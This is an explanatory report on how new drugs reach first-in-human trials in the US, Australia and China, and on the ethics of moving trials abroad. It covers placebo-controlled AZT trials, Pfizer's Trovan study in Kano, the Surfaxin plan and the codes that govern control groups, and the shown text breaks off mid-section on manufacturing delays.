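# Pressure to cut corners in cross-border clinical trials and AI-assisted medicine

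## How a treatment reaches its first human trial and who can refuse it

In a clinical trial, doctors give people a treatment to find out whether it is safe and whether it works. Regulators generally want this evidence before they let a company sell a new drug. Trials also bring money to hospitals and give patients early access to treatments, so governments compete to host them, while companies compete to reach patients first. Both kinds of competition create pressure to loosen the checks a treatment must pass before it is tested on people. Some of these checks catch dangers and others may only take time, and experts disagree about which are which. They now also disagree about the checks on drugs designed largely by AI and on medical software that uses AI.

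The sponsor of a trial is the company, hospital or person that starts it and is responsible for it. Testing in people usually has three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for the first signs of benefit, and phase 3 is meant to prove the benefit in larger groups. A first-in-human trial is the first study in which anyone receives the treatment, and is usually part of phase 1. The boundaries between phases are loose. For example, a well-designed phase 1 cancer trial can already give signs that the drug works, according to *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that argues for faster trials.

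### From the laboratory to the first dose

Suppose a small American company has a new pill for a lung disease. It first tests the compound in cells and animals to learn what it does in the body and at what dose it becomes toxic. Companies have historically tested the toxicity of this kind of pill in two animal species, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services' plan to speed up early trials. Only the company and its investors can stop the project at this stage, and they often have reason to.

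The company must also show that it can make the pill. The University of North Carolina's guide for researchers, *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Components*, lists the drug's composition, its stability and proof that one batch matches the next as requirements. This evidence also matters for safety, because the animal results apply to the batch the animals swallowed, and a later batch with different impurities is in effect a different substance.

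All this goes into an investigational new drug application (IND), the file that a sponsor must send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug in people. IFP describes a file of a few hundred to a few thousand pages in four parts: administrative papers, the animal data, the manufacturing data, and the trial plan (the protocol) with information about the doctors who will run it. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days of receiving the file, the sponsor needs no explicit approval from the agency to start the trial.

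An objection takes the form of a clinical hold, an FDA order that a trial may not start or must stop. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds for holding a phase 1 trial, including an unreasonable and significant risk of injury, doctors without the right training, a misleading summary of what is known about the drug, and too little information to judge the risk. In phases 2 and 3, the agency may also hold a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives. Examples of problems that can lead to a hold include an impurity that may be a health hazard, animal studies too limited to support the planned dose, and a plan to dose every volunteer at once with a drug that might cause a sudden reaction. The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before issuing the order. Once a hold is in place, the sponsor must answer every point in writing and wait until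 the FDA says that the trial may proceed.

An independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, next reviews the trial's risks and how the doctors will ask for consent. It can approve the protocol, demand changes or turn it down. Some boards are part of universities and hospital systems, while others are separate organisations, a few of them run for profit. HHS writes that some boards wait for the IND to take effect before starting their review, while IFP treats waiting as the usual practice.

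The hospital can also refuse a trial, even one the FDA has cleared. It negotiates a contract with the sponsor that settles payment and who bears the cost if a participant is harmed, and it does not have to sign.

The volunteer is the last person who can refuse. A doctor has to explain the purpose and the risks, and the volunteer has to agree before anything happens. The doctors then start with a low dose and raise it gradually in successive small groups, traditionally three patients to a dose level, until side effects set a limit. If a drug might provoke a violent reaction, they stagger the first doses so that they can spot trouble in one person before they treat the next. The FDA can still place a running trial on hold. The sponsor then cannot recruit anyone new, and patients already in the trial normally come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

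### Four routes

Australia and China have counterparts to most of these steps. The biggest difference is who must read the scientific file before the first dose.

In Australia the pill would usually go through the clinical trial notification scheme. The sponsor sends the protocol and the evidence to an ethics committee, which judges the scientific design and the balance of risk as well as the ethics. The hospital then decides whether the trial may run on its premises. The regulator is notified after both approvals, according to the *Cheat Sheet for research conducted under the Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme* (2025) from Monash Health, a Melbourne hospital group. The national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not evaluate any data when the notice arrives, but it may ask for the protocol of a first-in-human trial and put questions to the sponsor. Under a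 second scheme, clinical trial approval, the TGA reviews safety data before the trial starts. This scheme is mainly for high-risk or novel treatments such as gene therapy, and an ethics committee that lacks the expertise to judge a product can recommend using it. In either scheme the sponsor must be an Australian entity, so a foreign company needs a local subsidiary or partner to take responsibility for the trial.

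China has its own IND. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Life Sciences 2026* (2026), an ethics committee reviews the trial, the sponsor may ask to meet the drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), and the trial may start if the regulator's review centre raises no objection or query within 60 working days. Certain innovative drugs can use a faster route of 30 working days. Sponsors who use it must promise that the first Chinese participant will sign a consent form within 12 weeks, according to the *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025) from the China Center for Food and Drug International Exchange (CCFDIE). HHS overstates this requirement by presenting it as a condition of every Chinese IND.

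The remaining Chinese route is the investigator-initiated trial, which a hospital or researcher starts and which can run without the drug regulator's approval. The company's pill cannot use this route because national measures of 2024 limit such trials to drugs already on the market, except for trials of stem cells and somatic (ordinary body) cells, as Chambers' *Life Sciences 2025* (2025) reports. A new cell therapy could use it. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), in force since May 2026, now sets the procedure for such treatments. Laboratory and animal work must come first. Then the hospital's academic committee and ethics committee must both approve the study, and the hospital has five working days to file it with the health ministry. The ministry has experts evaluate the studies on file; it can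 suspend one that carries risks and must end one that carries major risks. A study can start once both committees approve, even before it is filed, so the ministry's evaluation may come after the first dose.

A company established in China can start an "investigator-initiated" study together with a hospital, so the label has become loose. The initiator decides whether its treatment belongs on this route, using a ministry list as a guide. *China New Biomedical Technology Regulations (Order No. 818) Enter into Force* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, points out that this leaves hospitals a great deal of discretion, since no study can begin without their committees' approval.

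| Route | Who must judge the science before the first dose | Part of the national authority | Who can refuse before the first dose | Open to a new pill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US IND | FDA | Reviews the file; trial may start after 30 days without a hold | FDA, ethics committee, hospital | Yes |
| Australian notification | Ethics committee | Receives a notice; may ask questions | Ethics committee, hospital | Yes |
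| Chinese IND | Drug regulator | Reviews the file; trial may start after 60 working days without objection (30 on the quicker route) | Drug regulator, ethics committee, hospital | Yes |
| Chinese investigator-initiated trial | Hospital's academic committee | Health ministry receives a filing after approval; can suspend or end the study | Hospital and its two committees | No; mainly new cell and gene therapies |

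Ethics committees have different responsibilities in each of these systems. An American board works alongside an FDA review of the toxicology. An Australian committee is the only body required to assess the toxicology before a volunteer takes the drug, so its choice of members matters a great deal. In the Chinese hospital route, both committees belong to the institution that will run the study and may have proposed it. They have more to lose by refusing a study than an outside regulator does, though this doesn't necessarily make them lenient.

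### Why the place of the first trial matters

A company can run its first trial in one country and use the results in another because regulators share an international standard, good clinical practice, for designing and running trials and for recording and reporting their data. The International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common technical guidelines for medicines, wrote it so that the United States, the European Union and Japan could accept one another's data. The TGA adds that other countries must hold their trials to equivalent principles if their data are to be accepted in those places. Madar, Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical trials*, report that the rules of the European Union, Britain and Australia include the newest version, published in January 2025, as does non-binding guidance in the United States. China has applied it since 31 March 2026, according to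 ClinRegs' *China Profile Updated*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health.

The shared standard leaves open whether a national regulator must review the file before the first dose. Australia applies the standard and does not require this review. Madar and colleagues expect that once countries share a baseline, sponsors will choose among them by how efficiently each implements it.

Gu and colleagues advise that a company may not use data from the Chinese hospital route directly to apply for approval of a drug, though it may be able to submit them to the Chinese regulator for reference. But Sami (2026) reports in *China’s new IIT rules could reshape early stage drug development* that panellists at an industry conference in 2026 described these trials as a growing source of early human data on cell and gene therapies.

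Small biotechnology companies have a financial reason to reach human trials quickly. They typically have no revenue and enough cash for about two years, and until someone has taken their drug, they can show investors only results from cells and animals. IFP cites an average rise of 87% in a company's valuation when it moves from laboratory research into human trials. Some of that rise probably reflects selection, since the drugs that get this far have already passed tests that others failed. But even a bad result is useful if the company can still afford to try something else, and getting that result six months sooner leaves it with more cash to do so.

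So a sponsor has a motive to compare countries' rules. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to do something because the rules there are lighter. The company is doing this if it takes its pill to Melbourne because no regulator there has to approve the manufacturing data. If it goes there because the city has many patients with the disease, doctors with long experience of first-in-human trials, or hospitals that charge less, that is ordinary business, because the choice would make sense even if the two countries had identical rules.

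In practice, the motives are mixed. Australia offers both the notification route and a refundable tax offset of up to 43.5% for small companies, so we can't tell which one attracted sponsors by counting the trials that moved there. Asking executives helps only a little. The executives IFP cites name speed as a primary reason, but speed can come from a lighter demand for evidence or from better organisation, such as a committee that meets the sponsor every week and reviews science and ethics at the same time. Only the lighter demand for evidence fits the definition of arbitrage.

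A race to the bottom happens when competitors lower protections step by step to avoid losing business to one another. A single sponsor can choose arbitrage, but a race also needs governments or rival firms to respond by giving up protection. Abolishing a form that never protected anyone does not count as giving up protection. The American reforms show how hard it is to tell whether a change does. HHS complains that other countries design their rules to lure early trials away, and in response it proposes to ask for less manufacturing and animal data before phase 1, while the FDA keeps the final decision. A critic can see this as the first step of a race, but HHS maintains that collecting the data it would drop delays trials by months without making them safer.

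### Four positions

Defenders of a single standard believe every participant is owed the same protection, wherever the trial takes place. Advocates of faster review believe much of the current delay protects nobody and regulators should remove it. Those who distrust foreign data think regulators should refuse results from trials they cannot check. Advocates of individual choice think informed adults should be free to accept a trial or treatment under lighter rules than their own country's.

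They disagree on several questions of fact: whether participants come to more harm where review before the trial is lighter, whether countries that tighten their rules lose trials, and whether a regulator can tell from a distance that a trial was conducted honestly. They also disagree on whether a volunteer's informed consent is enough to justify a risk that a regulator or an ethics committee would have refused, a question that counting injuries can't settle.

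## The case for one standard of protection everywhere

Defenders of a single standard argue that trials in poorer countries divide risk and benefit unfairly. When a sponsor moves a study to a poorer country, people there are the first to try an unproven treatment. If it works, the patients who get it are mostly in countries that can pay for it. The philosopher Alex John London complains that the developing world has too often borne the burdens of research while rich nations enjoyed most of the benefits. The participants did consent, but defenders doubt that consent makes the arrangement fair, since people with no other way to see a doctor have little reason to refuse. They conclude that participants should get the same protection everywhere, however bad their alternatives are.

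The premise about who benefits holds for only some trials. A trial of a malaria vaccine in Kenya mainly serves Kenyans and their neighbours, and few defenders of a single standard object to it. The argument also applies to rich countries. An Australian volunteer has good health care, but may take a drug whose file no regulator has examined, partly so that an American company can show its investors human data sooner. On this view, that volunteer deserves the same regulatory review of the drug as an American volunteer.

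### Why consent may not be enough

The premise about consent is the most disputed. Kingori (2015), in *The 'empty choice'*, studied it through the nurses, doctors and fieldworkers who ask for consent at research centres in two places in East and West Africa. Between 2007 and 2014 Kingori held 42 long interviews and 11 group discussions, and had an illustrator draw the scene that staff thought typical. In the drawing a mother brings her child to a government clinic, where one exhausted nurse faces a long queue and the vaccine may run out. A research clinic in the same grounds has chairs, modern equipment and no wait. Kingori suggested adding a fieldworker who invites the mother to join a study. The staff objected that this made them look coercive, when nobody needed to press her to join.

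Kingori calls this an "empty choice", a choice between options so unequal that only one is worth taking. A better consent form would not help, because the mother may already understand the offer fully.

Kingori's evidence comes from recruiters, though, and doesn't show whether the mothers regretted joining. The same scene can support the opposite conclusion, since the mother is better off with a research clinic next door. One principal investigator in the study argued that it would be wrong to take from poor Africans a choice that rich Americans and Europeans have, and wanted sponsors to pay participants a local wage. A fieldworker answered that choice doesn't stop bad things from happening to people and only makes those things their own fault.

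Brock (2002), in *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries*, concludes that the charge of coercion is not well founded. The usual reason is that coercion involves a threat to make someone worse off, whereas a place in a trial is an extra option. Defenders of a single standard can still argue that the terms may be exploitative even if the consent is valid, which is a narrower claim and easier to support. Exploitation in this sense means taking unfair advantage of people's weak position, which a sponsor can do even while helping them. A thirsty traveller who pays a thousand dollars for a bottle of water has consented and is better off, but most of us would still say that the seller acted wrongly.

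### Ethics dumping

Defenders of a single standard most want to stop "ethics dumping", in which a sponsor exports a research practice that its own country would refuse. According to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023), the term first appeared in 2013 in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme. The European Commission was worried about European organisations that carry out sensitive research outside the Union "in a way that would not be accepted in Europe".

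Some people seek out weaker rules on purpose. Liao and colleagues describe the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero, who proposed to transplant a living patient's head onto a donor's body. His university in Turin dismissed him. Canavero knew that no country in Europe or North America would approve the plan, so he found a partner in the Chinese city of Harbin. China's health authorities eventually stopped the project. This is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, because the rule Canavero wanted to escape was there to protect the patient.

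Others do it out of ignorance. Researchers may know too little about local medicine, literacy or power to foresee their study's effects there. Leisinger and Chatfield (2019), in *Working Together to Make the World a Healthier Place*, count both kinds as ethics dumping and describe a case where the two are hard to separate. Drug companies handed trials in India to contract research organisations, more than 300 of which sprang up quickly. Many of their staff lacked proper qualifications, and some failed to seek consent, recruited unsuitable patients or left side effects unmanaged. The sponsor may not have intended any of this, but Leisinger and Chatfield do not excuse it, because they hold that a company must investigate local conditions before the trial begins.

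Training and local partners can help a researcher who doesn't know local conditions, but they won't deter a surgeon who is travelling to avoid the rules at home. That surgeon will stop only when a funder, a hospital or a regulator refuses to support or allow the work.

In a 2018 blog post on a book of case studies from TRUST, an EU-funded project against ethics dumping, reidarlie complained that the book left the meaning of the term unclear. The complaint has some merit. Liao and colleagues include among their examples the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became three children. Several American scientists knew of the experiment, but He planned it in China and broke Chinese rules to do it, so it is hard to say who exported unethical research to whom. The Commission's test has a deeper problem. A trial may be unacceptable in Europe simply because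 every European patient can already get a good treatment. In the 1990s, people who all wanted to protect participants disagreed about whether the same trial is acceptable where almost nobody can get that treatment.

### AZT for pregnant women

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT (zidovudine) could prevent most transmission of HIV from mother to baby. The women took it five times a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and received it through a vein during labour, and their newborns took it for six weeks. HIV infected 22.6% of the babies in the placebo group and 7.6% in the AZT group. The regimen became standard care in the United States, but it cost about $800, and most of the women who needed it lived in countries that could not afford it or easily deliver it.

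Researchers therefore looked for something simpler, and many of them compared it with a placebo. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in a letter to the US health secretary. The *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* lists 15 trials in developing countries that withheld proven treatment from some or all of the women. The US government was paying for nine of them. In total, 4,758 women would receive a placebo, and another 5,270 would receive something no trial had yet proved effective, such as vitamin A. Both American trials on the same question gave all participants anti-HIV drugs.

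Public Citizen multiplied these 10,028 women by the 15-point gap between the two groups in the 1994 trial and estimated that the researchers could have prevented 1,504 infections. The estimate depends on generous assumptions. Public Citizen assumed that every unproven regimen was worthless; counting only the placebo groups gives 714 infections. It also assumed that AZT would work as well in Africa as it had in the United States and France, although many African mothers breastfeed, which can infect a baby after birth. Public Citizen still thought the estimate conservative, because untreated transmission in poor countries could be up to twice the rate it used.

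Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University ran one of these trials with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at two hospitals in Bangkok. Ethics committees in both countries approved the protocol, and 397 women gave written consent. Half took AZT tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy and during labour, and the other half took a placebo. All received infant formula and advice not to breastfeed. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* reports an estimated transmission risk of 9.2% with AZT and 18.6% with the placebo, with 17 children infected in the AZT group and 35 in the placebo group. The short course cost about $50.

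The CDC gives a good scientific reason for the placebo group. A few years earlier, 24.2% of untreated women in the same hospitals had passed on the virus. The rate among untreated women in the trial was lower, and nobody knew why. If the researchers had given everyone the short course and compared the result with the earlier rate, even a useless drug would have appeared to help.

A second trial in Thailand did not use a placebo. Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues (2000), in *A trial of shortened zidovudine regimens to prevent mother-to-child transmission*, assigned 1,437 women to four combinations of long and short zidovudine (AZT) treatment for mother and baby. The researchers stopped using the shortest combination after the first interim analysis, when its transmission rate was 10.5%, against 4.1% for the longest. At the end of the trial, the rate was 4.7% with long treatment for the mother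 and only three days for the baby, and 6.5% with the longest combination, which counted as equivalent. The researchers thus found a way to shorten the treatment without losing protection, while giving every woman AZT.

This disproves the claim that research in a poor country needed a placebo. But the trial included more than three times as many women as the one in Bangkok, and its results came out more than two years later. A country that could afford only the shortest course also needed to know whether that course was better than nothing, and a comparison with the full regimen answers this only indirectly. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials*, deny that placebo trials were quicker or would save more lives. They point out that by 1993 researchers already had data showing that most transmission happens in the last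 weeks of pregnancy and during delivery, so a short course aimed at that period was very likely to work.

The argument became bitter. Angell's editorial *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison. An essay in *Time* replied that African scientists had chosen the placebo design themselves, because it was achievable and would give lifesaving answers quickly. After the Bangkok result, the CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of its sister trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered all the women the short course.

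### Trovan in Kano

Early in 1996 bacterial meningitis broke out in Kano, in northern Nigeria. The charity Doctors Without Borders was already treating children there with chloramphenicol, a cheap antibiotic that the World Health Organization recommended for this use. The US company Pfizer had a new antibiotic called Trovan. If an oral form worked in children, they would not need injections or skilled staff to give them, and analysts expected the drug to earn a billion dollars. Pfizer had a plan for a trial within six weeks of hearing about the epidemic (Lee, 2010, *Informed consent*).

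Pfizer's doctors chose 200 sick children at Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital. One group received Trovan and the other ceftriaxone, an antibiotic already approved in the United States. The protocol called for a second blood test after five days and a switch to ceftriaxone for any child who wasn't responding to Trovan. The short-handed staff mostly skipped the test, so the only sign they had that the drug was failing was visible and often permanent damage. The ceftriaxone injections were very painful, and the staff cut later doses to a third of the recommended amount for children who were improving. Pfizer said the lower dose was more than sufficient. Ceftriaxone's manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, said the cut could have weakened the drug and skewed the comparison in Trovan's favour.

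Five children on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone died, and others were left blind, deaf or paralysed. Pfizer blames the epidemic and says that survival on Trovan was at least as good as on any other treatment, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Nigerians can sue Pfizer in US courts, rule appeals judges* (2009). The death count alone doesn't disprove this, since eleven deaths among 200 children is about 5.5%, and Lee puts the risk of death at under 15% even with early diagnosis and treatment. The similar number of deaths in the two groups doesn't rule out harm from Trovan either, because the comparison group may have received too little ceftriaxone.

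The evidence on consent is much stronger. Pfizer could not show that anyone had told the parents that the treatment was experimental, that they could refuse it, or that another organisation at the same site was offering a standard treatment free of charge. Staff were supposed to offer or read out documents in English or Hausa, but did not. Pfizer called this a procedural error and maintained that it had obtained verbal consent. These parents had a real alternative close at hand, unlike people facing Kingori's empty choice, and many later said they hadn't known their children were in an experiment.

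### A surfactant for premature infants

Premature babies often lack surfactant, the substance that lets the small air sacs of the lung open. Without it they can die of respiratory distress syndrome. By 2001 the United States had approved four surfactant products, and the treatment had been tested in dozens of randomised trials. Discovery Laboratories, a small Pennsylvania company, wanted approval for another, called Surfaxin. It planned to compare Surfaxin with an approved surfactant in Europe and with a placebo at hospitals without surfactant in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Mexico.

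Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study* quotes internal FDA papers that called such a trial unethical in the United States. The papers came from an FDA meeting entitled "Use of placebo-controls in life threatening diseases: is the developing world the answer?" The placebo group was to have 325 infants. Public Citizen assumed that 30% of them would die within 28 days, that respiratory distress would cause half of these deaths, and that surfactant would prevent 34% of that half, or 17 deaths. This estimate is crude. The 34% overstates the benefit because it comes from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the fall in risk when deaths are this common. But applying the reduction to only half of the deaths understates the benefit, because the earlier trials had measured deaths from all causes.

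The company's president told Public Citizen that the trial would now include an approved surfactant as a third group, and that if Surfaxin worked, the company would sell it at very low cost in the participating countries for ten years. The trial would still have a placebo group. The company dropped that group in April 2001 after a public campaign, according to Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001). It later tested Surfaxin against approved surfactants in a trial that included several Latin American hospitals.

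### What a control group should get

People disagree in these cases about the standard of care, meaning the treatment a sponsor owes to participants who don't get the new drug. Some think it must be the best proven treatment anywhere in the world, while others think it need only be the best that participants could get locally, which may be nothing.

Supporters of the world standard argue that researchers take on a doctor's duties when they enroll a patient. A researcher in Bangkok has no particular responsibility for a given pregnant woman until she joins the trial. The researcher is then one of her doctors, knows of a drug that would probably protect her child, and can supply it. The manufacturer of that drug, AZT, usually gave it to such trials free. Supporters also worry that if sponsors owe participants only what is locally available, the places with the worst care will become the most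 attractive for research, since many untreated patients fall ill there and a small trial can show a clear difference. A drug company could also reduce what it owes a control group by charging more for its own products, because local availability depends on price.

Supporters of the local standard argue that health ministries needed to know whether a $50 course would help women who were getting nothing, and that a comparison with an $800 course would not have shown this directly. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the US National Institutes of Health and the CDC at the time, argued that once governments had that answer, they could offer a proven, cheap regimen to every infected woman. Another argument, made in a letter in The New York Review of Books, was that the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code of research ethics, was written with only the industrialised world in mind,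 and that most developing countries could not deliver the "best proven" treatment it required.

The Trovan trial fails both the world standard and the local one. A proven treatment was available in the same hospital, so even the local standard required Pfizer to tell the parents about it and to give the control group a proper dose. The AZT and surfactant trials fail only the world standard, yet many people who accept the AZT trial reject the surfactant trial. In lecture slides comparing the two, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer notes that the AZT trial was meant to benefit poorer countries and had a stronger scientific need for a placebo. The company behind the surfactant trial wanted evidence it could use in the United States rather than a surfactant that Bolivia could afford, and leaving infants untreated was a quick way to get that evidence.

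This suggests that a local standard is defensible only when the local shortage is the problem under study. A sponsor can justify a weaker control by showing that the host country needs the answer, is likely to use it, and can't get an equally good one another way. The Bangkok trial meets the first two conditions, while the third is still in dispute. The surfactant plan met none. Ten years of cheap supply would have helped meet the second condition, but only after some infants had gone without a treatment that the company could have bought.

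### Trials that are unfair but better than nothing

Wertheimer's slides also raise the objection that is hardest for defenders of a single standard to answer, which is that neither the AZT trials nor the surfactant trial would have denied anyone a treatment they would otherwise have received. An infected woman was unlikely to get AZT outside the Bangkok trial but had an even chance of getting it inside. A baby in the surfactant trial would have had some chance of getting a drug that its hospital did not stock. Even if we agree that the terms are unfair, banning the trial means that the participants lose a benefit and the sponsor merely goes elsewhere. It seems odd to protect people from exploitation by leaving them worse off, particularly when nobody criticizes the sponsor who stays at home and helps no one. Jansen, in *Struggling with the Dilemma of Exploitation in the Developing World*,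 presents this as the central dilemma: if every control group must get active treatment, research becomes more expensive, and poor countries may lose the benefits of taking part.

The argument works only if the ban leads to no trial. Defenders of the ban can reply that sponsors usually have a third option, which is to run a better trial. Discovery Laboratories had said that the infants in its trial had no access to surfactant, but under pressure it found a way to give surfactant to all of them. The Thai trial without a placebo also went ahead. In both cases the sponsor could afford better terms, and a firm rule made it pay for them, or would have. Such a rule works like a minimum wage, in that it helps participants if the sponsor stays but harms them if the sponsor leaves. The disagreement is partly about how often sponsors leave, which two trials are too few to establish.

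A group of researchers and ethicists from rich and poor countries met in Malawi in 2001 and proposed a compromise called "fair benefits". Many codes required a sponsor to make a successful drug "reasonably available" in the country that tested it. The group thought this too narrow, because most drugs in phase 1 never reach the market, and a village may have more use for a clinic, a well or trained nurses than for the drug. They proposed letting the host community judge the whole package of benefits, including care during the trial, jobs, training and a share of any revenue. The community must be free to refuse, and a public record of earlier deals would help it see what others had obtained.

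Fair benefits respects the judgement of the people concerned and requires more of sponsors than a take-it-or-leave-it offer to participants, but its weakness is the bargaining. Alex John London and Kevin Zollman later objected that a sponsor who can choose among many poor communities will find one that accepts very little. Each community has reason to undercut the others, which creates a race to the bottom in benefits. A public record helps less than it seems to, because sponsors can also use it to see how little others have accepted. Brock would concentrate on the individuals who took the risk, and thinks that assurances about their future care answer the worry about exploitation better than a promise to make the drug available throughout the country. Those assurances are also easier to check, since the sponsor already has the participants' names.

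### What the codes require

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, publishes the Declaration of Helsinki and has rewritten its rule on control groups several times. The 1975 version promised every patient, including those in a control group, "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". After the AZT dispute, researchers, most of them American, lobbied for a change, and an early draft added that the method must be one "that would otherwise be available to him or her". This would have allowed trials to give control groups only the local standard of care. The Association rejected the draft after an international protest, as Public Citizen recounts in its surfactant letter. In 2000 the Association again required a comparison with the best current methods.

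The 2024 revision keeps the world standard with an exception. Where a proven treatment exists, researchers may use a placebo or a weaker treatment only if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from not receiving the best proven treatment. On the natural reading, this rules out both the Bangkok trial and the surfactant plan, since HIV infection and death are serious harms. A supporter of the local standard might reply that a woman who would have received nothing anyway faces no additional risk, but that reading would make the exception so wide that the rule would prohibit little. The revision also requires approval from ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host country. Before the trial, sponsors and researchers must arrange for participants to keep receiving a treatment that helps them, unless a committee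 agrees to an exception.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote its guidelines particularly with poorer countries in mind. The 2016 version generally requires researchers to give the control group an established effective treatment if one exists. They may substitute a placebo only when it is scientifically necessary and the added risk is minor. Research in a poor setting must also respond to the health needs or priorities of the people there, a condition that would have been hard for the surfactant plan to meet.

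Good clinical practice, the standard that regulators share, is much less specific on this point. Its latest version, ICH E6(R3), requires sponsors to follow the ethical principles that originate in the Declaration of Helsinki, but otherwise deals mainly with consent, safety monitoring, oversight and records. It does not specify what a control group should receive, so a sponsor can comply fully and still face the objection that Public Citizen made in 1997. Sponsors may hand tasks to contractors under the new version, but they keep ultimate responsibility for participants' safety and the data, so they cannot excuse failures by blaming a contractor. Lee had criticised the earlier version for treating sponsors as little more than supervisors.

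TRUST produced its own code in 2018, organised around fairness, respect, care and honesty. It consulted groups that researchers often study, including the San people of southern Africa and sex workers from a poor district of Nairobi. The code opposes research in a poorer country that a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict. It allows exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have, if the researchers explain them. This partly fixes the Commission's original test, which made no allowance for local conditions.

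### Who can enforce them

The World Medical Association and CIOMS can't fine a company or stop a trial. Their codes have force only where an organization with power over the sponsor adopts them, and each organization that could do so has a different weakness.

Doris Schroeder, who coordinated TRUST, considers funders the best placed to act because they can set conditions before any money changes hands. The European Commission made the TRUST code a mandatory reference for Horizon 2020 in August 2018, and applicants to its successor programme must follow it too. The European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership, a public funder of trials in Africa, also adopted the code in August 2018. But a company that pays for its own trial doesn't need the Commission's money, so these conditions would not have applied to Pfizer or Discovery Laboratories.

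Drug regulators have power over drug companies because they decide whether a drug may be sold. EU law requires trials conducted outside the Union to follow ethical principles equivalent to its own if they are used to support an application for approval. European regulators can disregard the results of a trial that doesn't, which would cost the sponsor far more than most fines. However, they usually see the file years after the last participant has left the trial. The rule deters sponsors who plan to sell in Europe and expect to get caught, but it does little for participants in trials that never come before a European regulator. The United States stopped relying on the Declaration of Helsinki in 2008 and now judges foreign trials run outside its own system by good clinical practice.

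Court remedies come even later. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical experiments on people without their free consent, and it binds more than 160 states. But Lee explains that nobody can sue on it directly in an American court. In 2001 the Kano families instead sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in the United States over violations of international law. A federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead in January 2009. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court reasoned that codes that are not individually binding can still help to prove a universally accepted norm. The firm also cites press reports of a separate settlement of about $75 million with the Nigerian authorities. The families and Pfizer settled in 2011, 15 years after the clinical trial, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer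 lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in USA)*.

Lee hoped that this ruling would make the codes enforceable, at least against American companies. The US Supreme Court has since made that much less likely. In 2013 it held that the statute does not normally cover conduct abroad, and in 2021 it held that general corporate decisions made in the United States are not enough for the statute to apply.

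Ethics committees can refuse a trial before it starts, whoever is paying for it. The AZT trials show how much their decisions depend on what the members believe. As far as Public Citizen could tell, most of those trials had passed committees in both the host country and the West, the double approval the Declaration now requires. Public Citizen partly blamed the host committees, whose members are often researchers of a higher social class than the participants and stand to gain prestige, and perhaps salary, from foreign projects.

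Members of such committees have mixed views. In 2016, Novoa-Heckel and Bernabe sent a questionnaire to 90 members of 18 Mexican committees and received 62 usable replies, which they report in *A survey in Mexico about ethics dumping in clinical research* (2019). More than 80% agreed that clinical research in Mexico was ethical. Nearly half agreed that ethics dumping was common there, and more than three quarters wanted action against it, but only a fifth said they could give an example of it. About two thirds thought free care and travel money unduly influenced patients' decisions to enrol, and about the same share thought participants received appropriate benefits.

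These answers can be consistent, since a member can think most trials are sound and a minority shameful. But they measure opinion, not how often ethics dumping happens. The term came from the questionnaire, most respondents had no case in mind, and the sample covered fewer than a tenth of Mexico's 190 registered committees. In written comments, some members mentioned sponsors who ended trials early once rich countries had filled their quotas, and tests of medicines whose use was restricted in their country of origin. About a third of members agreed that they felt free to answer openly, a third disagreed and a third took no position.

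## The case that much of the delay protects nobody

A country can drop work that protects no volunteers and still protect every volunteer equally. Advocates of faster review believe American companies do a lot of this work before a first-in-human trial. The Institute for Progress and the US health department both argue that companies lose most of their time before and after the FDA's 30-day review, and little during it. In their account, a small company spends months collecting manufacturing data that nobody needs yet. It then waits for an ethics committee that could have started earlier, and for hospital lawyers to agree on a contract.

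### From candidate to first dose

IFP estimates that a company needs about 26.5 months to get from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose in the United States, and about 19 months in Australia.

Manufacturing accounts for the largest share of the difference. The company first has to work out how to make the drug by running batches under different conditions, and write a detailed protocol for every step. This alone can take several months. The company also needs laboratory tests to check what it has made. American companies commonly validate these tests in full before phase 1, showing by experiment that each is specific, sensitive, accurate and precise. For a new biological drug or cell therapy, a single potency test can take six months to a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and validate. The FDA doesn't formally require full validation before phase 1.

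Companies also store samples of the drug for months to show that it doesn't degrade. Australian reviewers accept data that cover only the period of dosing, provided the company keeps testing during the trial. They also accept research-grade ingredients in some of the laboratory work and ask for less paperwork. IFP estimates the total time saved on manufacturing at six to nine months.

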